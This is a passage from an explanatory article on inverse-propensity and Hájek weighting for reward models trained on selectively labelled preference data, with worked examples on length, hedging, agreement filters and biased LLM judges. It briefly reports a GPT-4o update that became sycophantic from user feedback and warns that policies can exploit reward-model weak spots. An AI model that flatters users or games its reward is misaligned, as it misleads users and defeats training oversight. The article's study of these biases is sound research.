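# Inverse-Propensity Weighting for Reward Models Trained on Selectively Labelled Outputs

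## What does a reward model learn from, and who decides which outputs are labelled?

A reward model gives each of a language model's answers a score that should predict how much people would like it. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. They build the reward model from human judgements in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. People can judge only a small fraction of what a language model writes, and that fraction is rarely a random sample. Inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) is a statistical correction for such samples that weights each judged comparison in inverse proportion to the chance that someone would judge it.

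Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the method into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons of answers and train the reward model on them, partly because people find comparing two answers easier than writing an ideal one. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers now also use a lot of synthetic data, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback still plays a central role in this late phase of training.

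### From comparisons to scores

A completion is one answer that a language model generates for a prompt. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on RLHF, gives a typical pair of completions for a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The annotator picks the one that names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones, over one that is vague about light and the atmosphere and ends with "basically just physics".

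To turn such choices into scores, developers usually start from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every completion y to a prompt x has an unobserved reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring completion A to completion B depends only on the difference of their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means people split evenly, a gap of 1 means 73% prefer A, and a gap of 2 means 88% do. The reward gap therefore equals the log-odds of preferring A, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of preferring A. The absolute level of the scores has no meaning, because adding 5 to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Lambert calls the model "a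 useful approximation, not a law of nature".

Training then needs a penalty for wrong predictions. For one labelled pair it is the logistic loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen completion 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen one 2 points below. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the labelled pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this procedure is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two completions' features. In practice, the features come from a pretrained language model. Developers replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, then train the whole network. Even the fairly small LLaMA 7B supplies 4,096 features per completion.

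That average gives every labelled pair equal weight and leaves out unlabelled pairs, so the mix of labelled pairs determines which errors add most to the training loss.

Developers use the scores to train the language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions of answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a variant at Meta in which the policy writes four answers, the reward model selects one, and the policy trains on that one. They also used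 a reward model to forecast, before release, whether users would react better to a new chatbot. Errors in a reward model can therefore affect both the policy's training and the forecasts. Liu and colleagues warn that a strongly optimised policy can exploit the reward model's weak spots instead of getting better.

### The pool, the label and the target

Some notation keeps the rest precise. The pool is the set of all pairs of completions that could have received a label and over which the reward model ought to be accurate. For pair i in the pool, let X_i stand for its recorded features, such as length, topic and the models that wrote the two completions. Let Y_i be 1 if people prefer the first completion and 0 if they prefer the second. The selection indicator S_i is 1 if the pair ends up in the training data with a label, and 0 otherwise. The selection probability, or propensity, is the chance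 of that happening:

π_i = P(S_i = 1 | X_i)

Developers see Y_i only where S_i = 1. They would like to minimise the average loss over the whole pool, (1/N) Σ ℓ_i, where ℓ_i is the loss on pair i and N is the number of pairs in the pool. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the n labelled pairs, (1/n) Σ S_i ℓ_i. The two averages agree in expectation if π is the same for every pair, but can differ if π varies.

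Someone still has to decide which pool of pairs is the right one. The reward model will later score the outputs of a policy that training has changed, so the obvious candidate, the set of pairs that the current language model produces, does not match what it will score. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyse this mismatch in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. The parameters that fit the starting model's outputs best then generally differ from those that fit the later policy's outputs best, and collecting more labels from the starting model does not remove the difference. They also use weighting, and weight each pair by the probability of its two completions under the later policy divided by their probability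 under the starting model. This corrects for the change in what the language model writes, but correcting for annotators having labelled some of the original pairs more often than others is a separate step.

A target can also be a matter of convention. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The site deliberately showed some pairings far more than others, but Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose to rank models as if every pairing were equally common.

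### Five places where selection enters

Little is publicly known about how companies collect preference data. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human datasets that developers have released with their models, so much of what follows relies on HelpSteer, Chatbot Arena and a few company reports.

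Selection begins before any person sees a pair of outputs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew the prompts for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the third HelpSteer dataset, from two public collections of chatbot conversations, stratified by language or by topic and complexity. Two different models, out of 17, answered each prompt, and the team removed material that looked unsafe. Two answers by the same model could therefore never form a pair, although a reward model in reinforcement learning mostly compares answers by one model. Lambert reports that the field prefers to use completions from the model under training or its close relatives. Another common method pairs the highest-rated of several completions with a random lower-rated one, so two middling completions can never be paired. UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4, uses this method.

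Because labels cost money, an algorithm often picks which pairs to send for labelling. Liu and colleagues show that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p) times a term that grows with the difference in features between the completions, where p is the probability that a labeller prefers the first completion. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when people split evenly, 0.09 when 90% agree and below 0.01 when 99% do, so a rule based on it picks borderline pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a rule that queries near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. Chatbot Arena's algorithm picks pairs of models instead of pairs of answers. Chiang and colleagues made the chance of showing a pairing proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval, which concentrated votes on closely matched models.

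*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) introduces two selection methods that give priority to pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, rather than to close calls. Whichever pairs an algorithm favours, its operators can log the selection probabilities, at least for this step, provided that the algorithm draws at random. A rule that always takes the top-scoring pair gives every other pair a probability of zero at that moment.

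A person who is shown a pair of responses may still decline to choose between them. Annotators for HelpSteer3 could mark that neither response was valid. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for one answer, declare a tie, call both bad, keep chatting until they can pick a winner, or close the window without voting. They also write their own prompts, so they determine which topics the responses cover.

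Ratings from ordinary users are the most selective source. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of the coding assistant Cider Chat for nine weeks. In about 36,000 turns of conversation they pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down some 200 times, or 0.6% of turns. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of chatbot messages received a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. The hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI, and users often gave them to end a chat on a warm note. Sharma and colleagues describe the people who rate Claude's answers as a self-selected group, likelier to respond when an answer was notably helpful or notably problematic. (A thumb or a heart rates one completion and not a pair, but the selection problem has the same form.)

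Han and colleagues went further and counted messages without a heart as negative examples. Their model therefore estimates the chance that a user will react, which depends on both whether the user likes the answer and whether they bother to say so. It sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users seldom send hearts when a chatbot refuses a request. The researchers also raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%, about a hundred times the rate in real traffic.

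In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the reward signals for a GPT-4o update. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company attributes the problem to a combination of changes and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It does not establish how much of that tendency came from label bias, a systematic error in people's judgements, and how much came from pleased users giving feedback more often than others.

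Finally, dataset builders filter the labels they already have. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair on a scale from −3 to 3. They discarded a pair if even one annotator had called both answers invalid, kept the three judgements closest to one another, and dropped the pair if these still differed by more than 2 points. They released the pairs that averaged to a tie but left them out of reward-model training. These rules remove contested and evenly matched pairs, which many selection algorithms are designed to find. Chatbot Arena filters out conversations that mention a model or company by name. According to Lambert, buyers of commercial data expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones because of poor quality.

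A pair must pass every step, so its selection probability π is the product of the probabilities of passing each one. Suppose an algorithm sends out 10% of the pairs of a certain kind, annotators give a verdict on 80% of those, and the filter keeps 90% of the verdicts. Then π = 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.072. A developer who logs only the first factor still needs the other two to calculate π.

### Ignorable and quality-driven selection

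How much harm uneven selection can do, and whether weights can repair it, depends heavily on what drives it. Selection is ignorable if, among pairs with the same recorded features, the chance of a label does not depend on which completion people prefer:

P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X)

If a restaurant puts a comment card on every second table at weekends and every tenth table on weekdays, and every guest with a card fills it in, weekend guests will be over-represented. But within each part of the week the cards come from a fair sample of diners, and the owner knows which day each card came from.

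Quality-driven selection is the case where the equation fails, because the chance of a label depends on the preference itself, even among outputs with the same recorded features. For example, people are more likely to review a restaurant online after a superb or dreadful dinner than after a decent one, and accounting for a recorded feature such as the day of the week does not remove that difference.

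Under this definition, whether selection is ignorable depends on what the developer records. An algorithm that sends out borderline pairs for labelling chooses them by a predicted score, which it computes before anyone gives a label. If the developer keeps that score, selection is ignorable given the score. If the developer keeps only the length and topic, the same procedure can become quality-driven, because the score contained information about preferences that length and topic lack. Filters that act on the judgements themselves, like the disagreement rule in HelpSteer3, are hard to make ignorable by recording any set of features, because they select on what the reward model should predict.

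### A pool of 10,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has a pool of 10,000 pairs of answers and wants a reward model that is accurate over this pool. In 8,000 pairs both answers are short, and in 2,000 both are long. In every pair, one answer is more detailed than the other, and the label records whether people prefer the more detailed one.

The developer sends pairs of long answers to annotators more often than pairs of short ones. A short pair has a 5% chance of being labelled and a long pair has a 50% chance, which yields 400 labelled short pairs and 1,000 labelled long pairs. People prefer the more detailed answer in 70% of the short pairs but in only 40% of the long pairs, because they tire of detail when answers are long.

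| Answers in the pair | Pairs in the pool | Selection probability π | Labelled pairs | More detailed answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 70% |
| Long | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 40% |

Among pairs of the same length, the ones that go to the annotators are chosen at random, so the labelled pairs show the same preferences on average as the unlabelled ones. Selection in the example is therefore ignorable if the developer has recorded the length.

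## When does favouring long, confident or borderline outputs bias the reward model?

Labelling some kinds of pairs more often than others can bias a reward model if selection is not ignorable, or if no setting of the model's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. In either case, the scores can settle on wrong values, and more labels collected in the same way will not correct them. When selection is ignorable and the model can reproduce the preferences exactly, a developer who labels half of the long pairs and a twentieth of the short ones can still arrive at the right scores.

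### Why uneven labelling can be harmless

Take all the pairs in the pool that have the same features x, and let p(x) be the share of people who prefer the first completion. If the reward model predicts a share q(x), its expected logistic loss on those pairs is

loss(x) = −p(x) ln q(x) − (1 − p(x)) ln(1 − q(x)) = H(p(x)) + KL(p(x) ‖ q(x))

The term H(p(x)) is the loss that remains even under perfect prediction, because people disagree. The term KL(p(x) ‖ q(x)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting q(x) when the truth is p(x). It is zero if q(x) equals p(x) and positive otherwise.

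Training minimises the average of these losses over the labelled pairs. If f(x) is the share of the pool with features x, pairs with those features count in proportion to f(x)π(x). Uneven selection changes these proportions, but if it is ignorable, it does not change p(x). A parameter setting with q(x) = p(x) for every x makes every divergence zero, so it minimises the average whatever the proportions are.

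Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) gives this proof for any model fitted by maximum likelihood, as reward models are. It assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. Tian credits the original analysis to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The unweighted fit is consistent, meaning it converges to the truth as the number of labels grows, provided the labelled pairs also vary enough to determine every parameter.

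When the model is misspecified, no parameter setting brings all the divergences to zero, and reducing the error on one kind of pair increases it on another. Training minimises the average loss, so the proportions f(x)π(x) determine which errors count most. White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) that the estimates still converge to a well-defined limit, which here is the best fit to the labelled pairs and need not be the best fit to the pool. White also showed that the standard statistical tests become invalid under misspecification. A developer may therefore see a stable estimate with a shrinking margin of error even though the estimate is wrong for the pool.

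### Long answers

The pool of 10,000 pairs shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the developer fits a reward model with a single parameter θ, which says that the more detailed answer is better by θ points whatever the length. The loss is lowest when σ(θ) equals the share of training pairs in which the more detailed answer won. Over the whole pool that share is

(8,000 × 0.70 + 2,000 × 0.40) / 10,000 = 64%, so θ = ln(0.64 / 0.36) = +0.575

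Over the labelled pairs it is

(400 × 0.70 + 1,000 × 0.40) / 1,400 = 48.6%, so θ = ln(0.486 / 0.514) = −0.057

People prefer the more detailed answer in nearly two-thirds of the pool, but the reward model learns the opposite preference, so a policy trained on it would learn to leave detail out. A pool ten times as large, with the same selection probabilities, would still give 48.6%.

Suppose the developer adds a second parameter so that the value of detail can differ between short and long pairs. Fitting the model to the same 1,400 labels without weights gives a gap of +0.847 for short pairs and −0.405 for long ones. These gaps match the true preferences of 70% and 40%.

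| Reward model | Trained on | Prediction, short pairs | Prediction, long pairs | Average loss over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | Labelled pairs | 48.6% | 48.6% | 0.702 |
| One parameter | Whole pool | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0.653 |
| Two parameters | Labelled pairs | 70.0% | 40.0% | 0.623 |

A model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.693, slightly better than the one-parameter model trained on the labelled pairs. Even the one-parameter model trained on the whole pool is wrong about every pair, because it predicts a preference of 64% and no kind of pair has that preference. Labelling the whole pool, or using weights to imitate it, gives the one-parameter model the best compromise between the kinds of pair, but adding the missing feature would let the model fit each kind separately.

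For the one-parameter model, the size of the error follows a simple formula:

labelled share − pool share = Cov(π, p) / mean(π)

Here, dividing the covariance of −0.0216 by the mean selection probability of 0.14 gives the drop of 15.4 percentage points, from 64% to 48.6%. If people preferred detail equally often at both lengths, the covariance would be zero and oversampling long pairs would cause no bias.

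A large reward model reads the whole text, so it probably has a feature for length, but it may still lack information about who is judging. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven preference datasets and found that the same trait can raise a response's win rate in one and lower it in another. In data from Reddit, giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised the win rate by 8 percentage points after adjustment for length. In PRISM, whose annotators often discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion, asserting definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points. They also estimate that 18% of annotators in a third dataset, Community Alignment, prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, unlike the majority.

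A reward model that takes only the prompt and the answers as input must average over such groups, unless the text reveals the group. The number of labels from each group then determines the average, much as the number of long pairs did in the example. Recording each annotator's group can make selection ignorable, but the reward model is still misspecified if it does not take the group as an input.

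### Confident answers

Selection that favours confident answers can leave a reward model with almost no evidence about hedged ones. Suppose the model's score has one parameter for detail and another, h, for hedging. The loss multiplies h by the difference in hedging between the two answers in a pair. If every labelled answer is confident, that difference is always zero, so every value of h fits the labels equally well.

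A few labels help little. If the pool holds 1,000 pairs of a hedged and a confident answer, and each pair has a 0.1% chance of being labelled, the developer expects one label and has a 37% chance of getting none. If the only label favours the confident answer, the loss keeps falling however negative h becomes, so the final value of h depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large parameters.

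If hedged answers are never labelled, a neural reward model scores them based partly on features they share with labelled answers, such as vagueness or refusal. That score is an extrapolation, which may be right but cannot be checked against the labels. Inverse-propensity weighting does not solve this problem, because it requires every kind of answer to have a nonzero probability of being labelled (the overlap condition).

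Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its labels express. A dataset can measure a preference only if the two answers in a pair differ in that respect. PRISM's answers came independently from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt with instructions to express diverse values, and the pairs differ more in content, such as whether an answer mentions social justice. Annotators in both projects had the same instructions, so the difference between the datasets probably comes from how the researchers generated the answers.

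Extrapolation can also go wrong when a feature appears in the labels, but only with certain prompts. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions asked. A reward model could carry the penalty over to questions where sustainability matters. Movva and colleagues raise a similar worry about HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, where expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered the win rate by 14 points. People may simply have wanted an answer where a good one was available, but a reward model could learn to penalise all uncertainty.

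The supply of hedged answers also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examined expressions of certainty in answers by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It reports that 59% of these expressions in Japanese weakened the claim, whereas 80% in Mandarin strengthened it. A developer who samples the same number of pairs in each language could therefore learn much less about hedging in Mandarin.

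### Borderline pairs chosen by the current model

Active-learning rules often select pairs with close current scores for labelling. The algorithm computes these scores from text that is also in the reward model's input, so the selection is ignorable given that input as well as given the scores. If people prefer the first answer in 60% of a group of near-ties, they will also prefer it in about 60% of the labelled pairs from that group. A correctly specified reward model will then learn the right reward gap, log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

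The risk is that the reward model mispredicts preferences for pairs that are not close. Under Bradley–Terry, reward gaps add up, so the gap between answers A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Each gap is 0.847, so the gap between A and C is 1.695, and the model predicts that people prefer A to C 84% of the time.

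If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 70% of the time each, no set of scores can fit all three comparisons, however large the network. Trained on equal numbers of labels for each pair, the model would predict 64%, 64% and 76%. If a near-tie rule never sent out A and C for labelling because they had the widest predicted gap, the model would predict 70%, 70% and 84%. It would fit the borderline pairs perfectly but overstate the difference between the best and worst answers.

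Some researchers favour clear-cut pairs over borderline ones. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, then discarded the pairs whose two responses it scored similarly. They argue that one vote is a poor guide to the true preference when opinion is nearly even. As a check, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. It gave the same verdict all twelve times for over half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest score gaps, but for fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it agreed with the original labels 83% of the time.

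Lin and colleagues report that reward models trained on the remaining pairs did better, despite having fewer labels. Part of the improvement is hard to interpret because one of their main measures, calibrated accuracy, uses the probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference in scores, so it can rise just because the gaps widen. Selection is also not quite ignorable in their procedure. The initial model had already trained on the labels of the pairs it scored, so it could give a pair a large gap because it had memorised the label.

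### Filtering on human agreement

Discarding pairs because annotators disagreed may look like another way to drop borderline pairs, but it acts on the votes themselves. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and three randomly chosen annotators vote independently. The chances of a unanimous verdict are

- for A: 0.6³ = 0.216
- for B: 0.4³ = 0.064

Among unanimous pairs, A therefore wins 0.216 / 0.280 = 77% of the time. The odds in favour of A rise from p / (1 − p) to p³ / (1 − p)³, which triples the log-odds from 0.405 to 1.216.

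Now suppose the developer keeps only the 2–1 splits and labels each with the majority's choice. The chances are

- two votes for A: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432
- two votes for B: 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288

The ratio is 1.5, the same as 0.6 / 0.4, so A wins 60% of these pairs and the log-odds do not change. They would change if the developer kept the individual votes, since every 2–1 split contains a vote for each side.

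| Pairs kept | Label used | Share for A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | One vote | 60.0% | 0.405 |
| All | Majority of three | 64.8% | 0.610 |
| Unanimous only (28% of pairs) | Majority | 77.1% | 1.216 |
| 2–1 splits only (72% of pairs) | Majority | 60.0% | 0.405 |
| 2–1 splits only (72% of pairs) | All three votes | 53.3% | 0.134 |

If a developer uses majority labels and keeps only the pairs in which the winner leads by exactly d votes, the log-odds are d times their true value. Keeping only 4–1 verdicts among five annotators therefore has the same effect as keeping only 3–0 verdicts among three.

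A more flexible reward model does not solve this problem. In the running example, the two-parameter model recovered 70% for short pairs and 40% for long ones from ordinary labels. Although it has the right form, it would converge to 93% and 23% if trained only on unanimous verdicts, because selection would then depend on quality.

If every pair goes through the same filter, all the gaps triple and the ranking of answers stays correct, but the policy can still change. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty for drifting from the starting model by that constant. A developer who trains on unanimous pairs and leaves the penalty setting unchanged would in effect cut the penalty to a third. If only some data sources filter this way, the gaps stretch unevenly and the ranking can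 change too.

### When the judgements themselves are biased

So far we have assumed that the labels fairly record what people prefer. Label bias, where they don't, is a separate problem from uneven selection. Movva and colleagues write the process that generates a preference dataset as a product of three distributions: over prompts, over pairs of answers given a prompt, and over labels given a pair. Uneven ignorable selection changes the mix of prompts and answers, whereas label bias affects the distribution of labels given a pair, which weighting does not change.

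Suppose annotators skim short pairs and take detail as a sign of effort, so that they choose the more detailed answer in 70% of those pairs, when after careful reading they would choose it in 65%. Careful reading of the whole pool would give a figure of 60%, but correct weights give 64% because they reproduce the judgements that annotators actually made. Weighting increases the influence of the error here because short pairs make up 29% of the labels but 80% of the pool. The 5-point error therefore adds 1.4 points to the unweighted average and 4 points to the weighted one.

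Longer answers tend to win votes, by amounts that vary widely between datasets. The largest recent figure comes from *RSI Arena* (2026), an experiment in which ten AI agents each trained a language model and people compared the models' answers. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters compared with 940.

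These numbers do not measure label bias, because longer answers often contain more. In *RSI Arena*, the lowest-rated models often gave very short answers. One had a median length of 61 tokens (words or pieces of words). After later training raised its median to 508, it closed most of its gap to a reference model. Another model kept its rank when its median fell from 519 tokens to 305.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tried to separate length from other traits in about 137,000 decisive votes on Compar:IA, a French government website for comparing chatbots. After they adjusted for formatting and for which model wrote each answer, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, or a 52% win rate in an otherwise even contest. They caution that this remaining effect may not be bias, since a longer answer may be more complete.

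Experiments that change one trait at a time give better evidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to make them, for example, wordier or vaguer while keeping the rest roughly the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait. Across five traits, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with a reward model's choices. On average, the reward model favoured traits that people mildly disliked.

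One likely reason is that ordinary training pairs seldom isolate such traits. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with list formatting in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had it. In real data, lists often come with better organised content, and few pairs show a list without such content. This is the same shortage of evidence as with hedged answers. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added artificial pairs in which the altered answer lost, disagreement between models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

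Reward models can be biased either for or against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be lengthened or shortened and remain correct. An older model favoured verbose answers, but some state-of-the-art ones penalised them.

Evidence about confidence is more mixed. Participants in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* relied too much on strongly worded answers in every language tested, which suggests that raters could also reward unearned confidence. But the effect of confidence on votes has opposite signs in Reddit and PRISM, so it depends on the setting. Correcting one bias can also introduce another. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted points for length while training a small language model, its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on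 open-ended factual questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty.

### Judge errors that cancel out over the pool

Label bias and selection can also interact. Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and often check them against a reference sample of human votes. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can pass such a check and still bias a reward model when an algorithm chooses which pairs to label.

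For a pair z, let δ(z) be the judge's probability of preferring the first answer minus the human probability, and let X(z) be the difference between the two answers' features. The judge's errors pull the reward model's parameters away from the human ones only if the average of δ(z)X(z) over the training pairs differs from zero. Selection changes that average:

average over selected pairs = average over the pool + pool average of (ω(z) − 1) δ(z) X(z)

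Here ω(z) is the frequency of pair z among the selected pairs divided by its frequency in the pool. Errors that cancel over the pool may not cancel over the selected pairs, because some pairs are more common there than in the pool.

In a variant of the running example, people prefer the more detailed answer in 64% of pairs at both lengths, so the one-parameter model is correct and human labels would cause no bias. A judge overstates this preference by 5 points for short pairs and understates it by 20 points for long ones. These errors cancel over the pool (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0), but they average −12.9 points among the 1,400 selected pairs. The judge therefore picks the more detailed answer in only 51.1% of the selected pairs, and the learned gap falls from 0.575 to 0.046.

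Reweighting the pairs to match the pool's proportions would restore the 64%, but it would not remove the judge's errors. A reward model with separate parameters for short and long pairs would still learn 69% and 44%, respectively.

Du and colleagues instead estimate the judge's deviations together with the human reward, using some trusted human labels. They then select comparisons that are informative about the human reward even after allowing for those deviations. They tested the method on 49,635 archived Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 judges. They mainly measured how far the resulting policy was from one based on a reward model fitted to separate human votes.

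On that measure, their method had an average error of 1.99 (in thousandths), compared with 2.81 for a matched rule that ignored judge deviations when choosing pairs, and 4.88 for random selection. An entropy rule, which favours comparisons where the prediction is close to even, did much worse, with an error of 13.42. The method needs enough past data to learn how the judge deviates, and the matched rule did better in a simulation with little such data. The methods differed much less in how well they predicted held-out human choices, with accuracy ranging from 57.1% for the entropy rule to 58.3% for the new method.

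## How do inverse-propensity and Hájek weighting work, and what do they guarantee?

Inverse-propensity weighting makes each labelled pair stand in for the unlabelled pairs of the same kind. In the running example, a short pair has a 5% chance of getting a label, so one in 20 short pairs is labelled, and each of those gets a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20. A labelled long pair gets a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2. The 400 labelled short pairs then count as 8,000 and the 1,000 labelled long pairs count as 2,000, which match the numbers in the pool.

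People prefer the more detailed answer in 280 of the labelled short pairs and 400 of the labelled long ones. The weighted share is therefore

(280 × 20 + 400 × 2) / 10,000 = 64%

These weights raise the gap that the one-parameter reward model learns from −0.057 to +0.575, the same value it learns from labels on the whole pool.

### The Horvitz–Thompson loss

Horvitz and Thompson published the method in 1952 for estimating population averages from surveys. Applied to a reward model with parameters θ, it gives the loss

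L_HT(θ) = (1/N) Σ S_i ℓ_i(θ) / π_i

The sum runs over the whole pool, but unlabelled pairs have S_i = 0 and add nothing. The proof that this loss is unbiased takes two lines:

E[S_i ℓ_i / π_i | X_i] = E[S_i | X_i] × E[ℓ_i | X_i] / π_i = E[ℓ_i | X_i]

E[L_HT(θ)] = (1/N) Σ E[ℓ_i(θ)], the expected loss over the pool

The first line uses ignorable selection to split the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. It then cancels E[S_i | X_i] against π_i, since the two are equal. Because the reward model reads the full text, the split also requires that, given the recorded features, selection not depend on anything else in the text.

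*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) presents Zadrozny's 2004 version of this theorem, which multiplies every weight by the average selection probability. Here that probability is 0.14, so the weights become 2.8 and 0.28 and average 1 over the labelled pairs.

The weighted loss is unbiased for any fixed θ. Unlike the unweighted fit, the θ that minimises it also converges to the best fit for the pool as the number of labels grows, even if the model is misspecified.

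### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The number of labelled pairs of each kind varies by chance. Suppose 420 short pairs get labels instead of the expected 400, a difference of about one standard deviation, and people still prefer detail in 70% of them. The Horvitz–Thompson estimates are then 66.8% for the share preferring the more detailed answer and 37.2% for the share preferring the other. These add up to 104% because the weights of the labelled pairs sum to 10,400, while the pool contains 10,000 pairs.

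Hájek weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

L_H(θ) = (Σ S_i ℓ_i(θ) / π_i) / (Σ S_i / π_i)

The two shares become 6,680 / 10,400 = 64.2% and 35.8%. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) shows that the Hájek estimate equals the Horvitz–Thompson estimate plus a correction for total weight that is too high or too low. Here the total is 4% too high, so the correction is −0.04 × 64.2 = −2.6 percentage points.

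The division introduces a small bias, because the numerator and the denominator both vary from sample to sample, and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Worth Weighting?*, give an approximation:

bias ≈ −Cov(y, w) / E[n]

Here y is the quantity to be averaged, w is the weight scaled as in Zadrozny's theorem, and E[n] is the expected number of labels. In the example, the covariance is 0.121 and E[n] is 1,400, so the Hájek bias is about −0.009 percentage points, whereas the unweighted share was off by 15.4 points. Ten times as many labels would reduce the Hájek bias to a tenth.

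In return, the estimate usually varies less. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, cover both estimators with one formula for large samples:

variance ≈ (1/N) × pool average of ((1 − π) / π) × (y − λμ)²

where μ is the pool average of y, and λ is 0 for Horvitz–Thompson and 1 for Hájek. The Horvitz–Thompson variance depends on the size of y itself, so the estimate fluctuates even if y is the same for every pair. The Hájek variance depends only on how far y is from its average. In the example, the standard deviation is 3.3 percentage points for Horvitz–Thompson and 1.8 for Hájek. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, ran simulations with selection probabilities between 1% and 99%, and found that the mean squared error of Horvitz–Thompson was 1.6 to 4.3 times that of Hájek.

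Hájek can do worse than Horvitz–Thompson if y tends to be high where the selection probability is high. This can happen when y is the loss and the selection rule favours borderline pairs. Even a perfect reward model has an expected loss of 0.69 on an exact tie, but only 0.056 on a pair where 99% of people agree. If the 2,000 pairs with a 50% selection probability were ties, and the other 8,000 were pairs with 99% agreement, Horvitz–Thompson would estimate the pool loss with slightly lower variance.

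### Basu's elephants

The best-known argument for normalising is a humorous story, *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971). A circus owner wants a rough estimate of the total weight of his 50 elephants from weighing only one. Three years earlier, an elephant called Sambo had the average weight of the herd, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this method is biased. They agree to pick an elephant at random, with a 99/100 chance for Sambo and a 1/4,900 chance for each of the other 49.

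They draw Sambo, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

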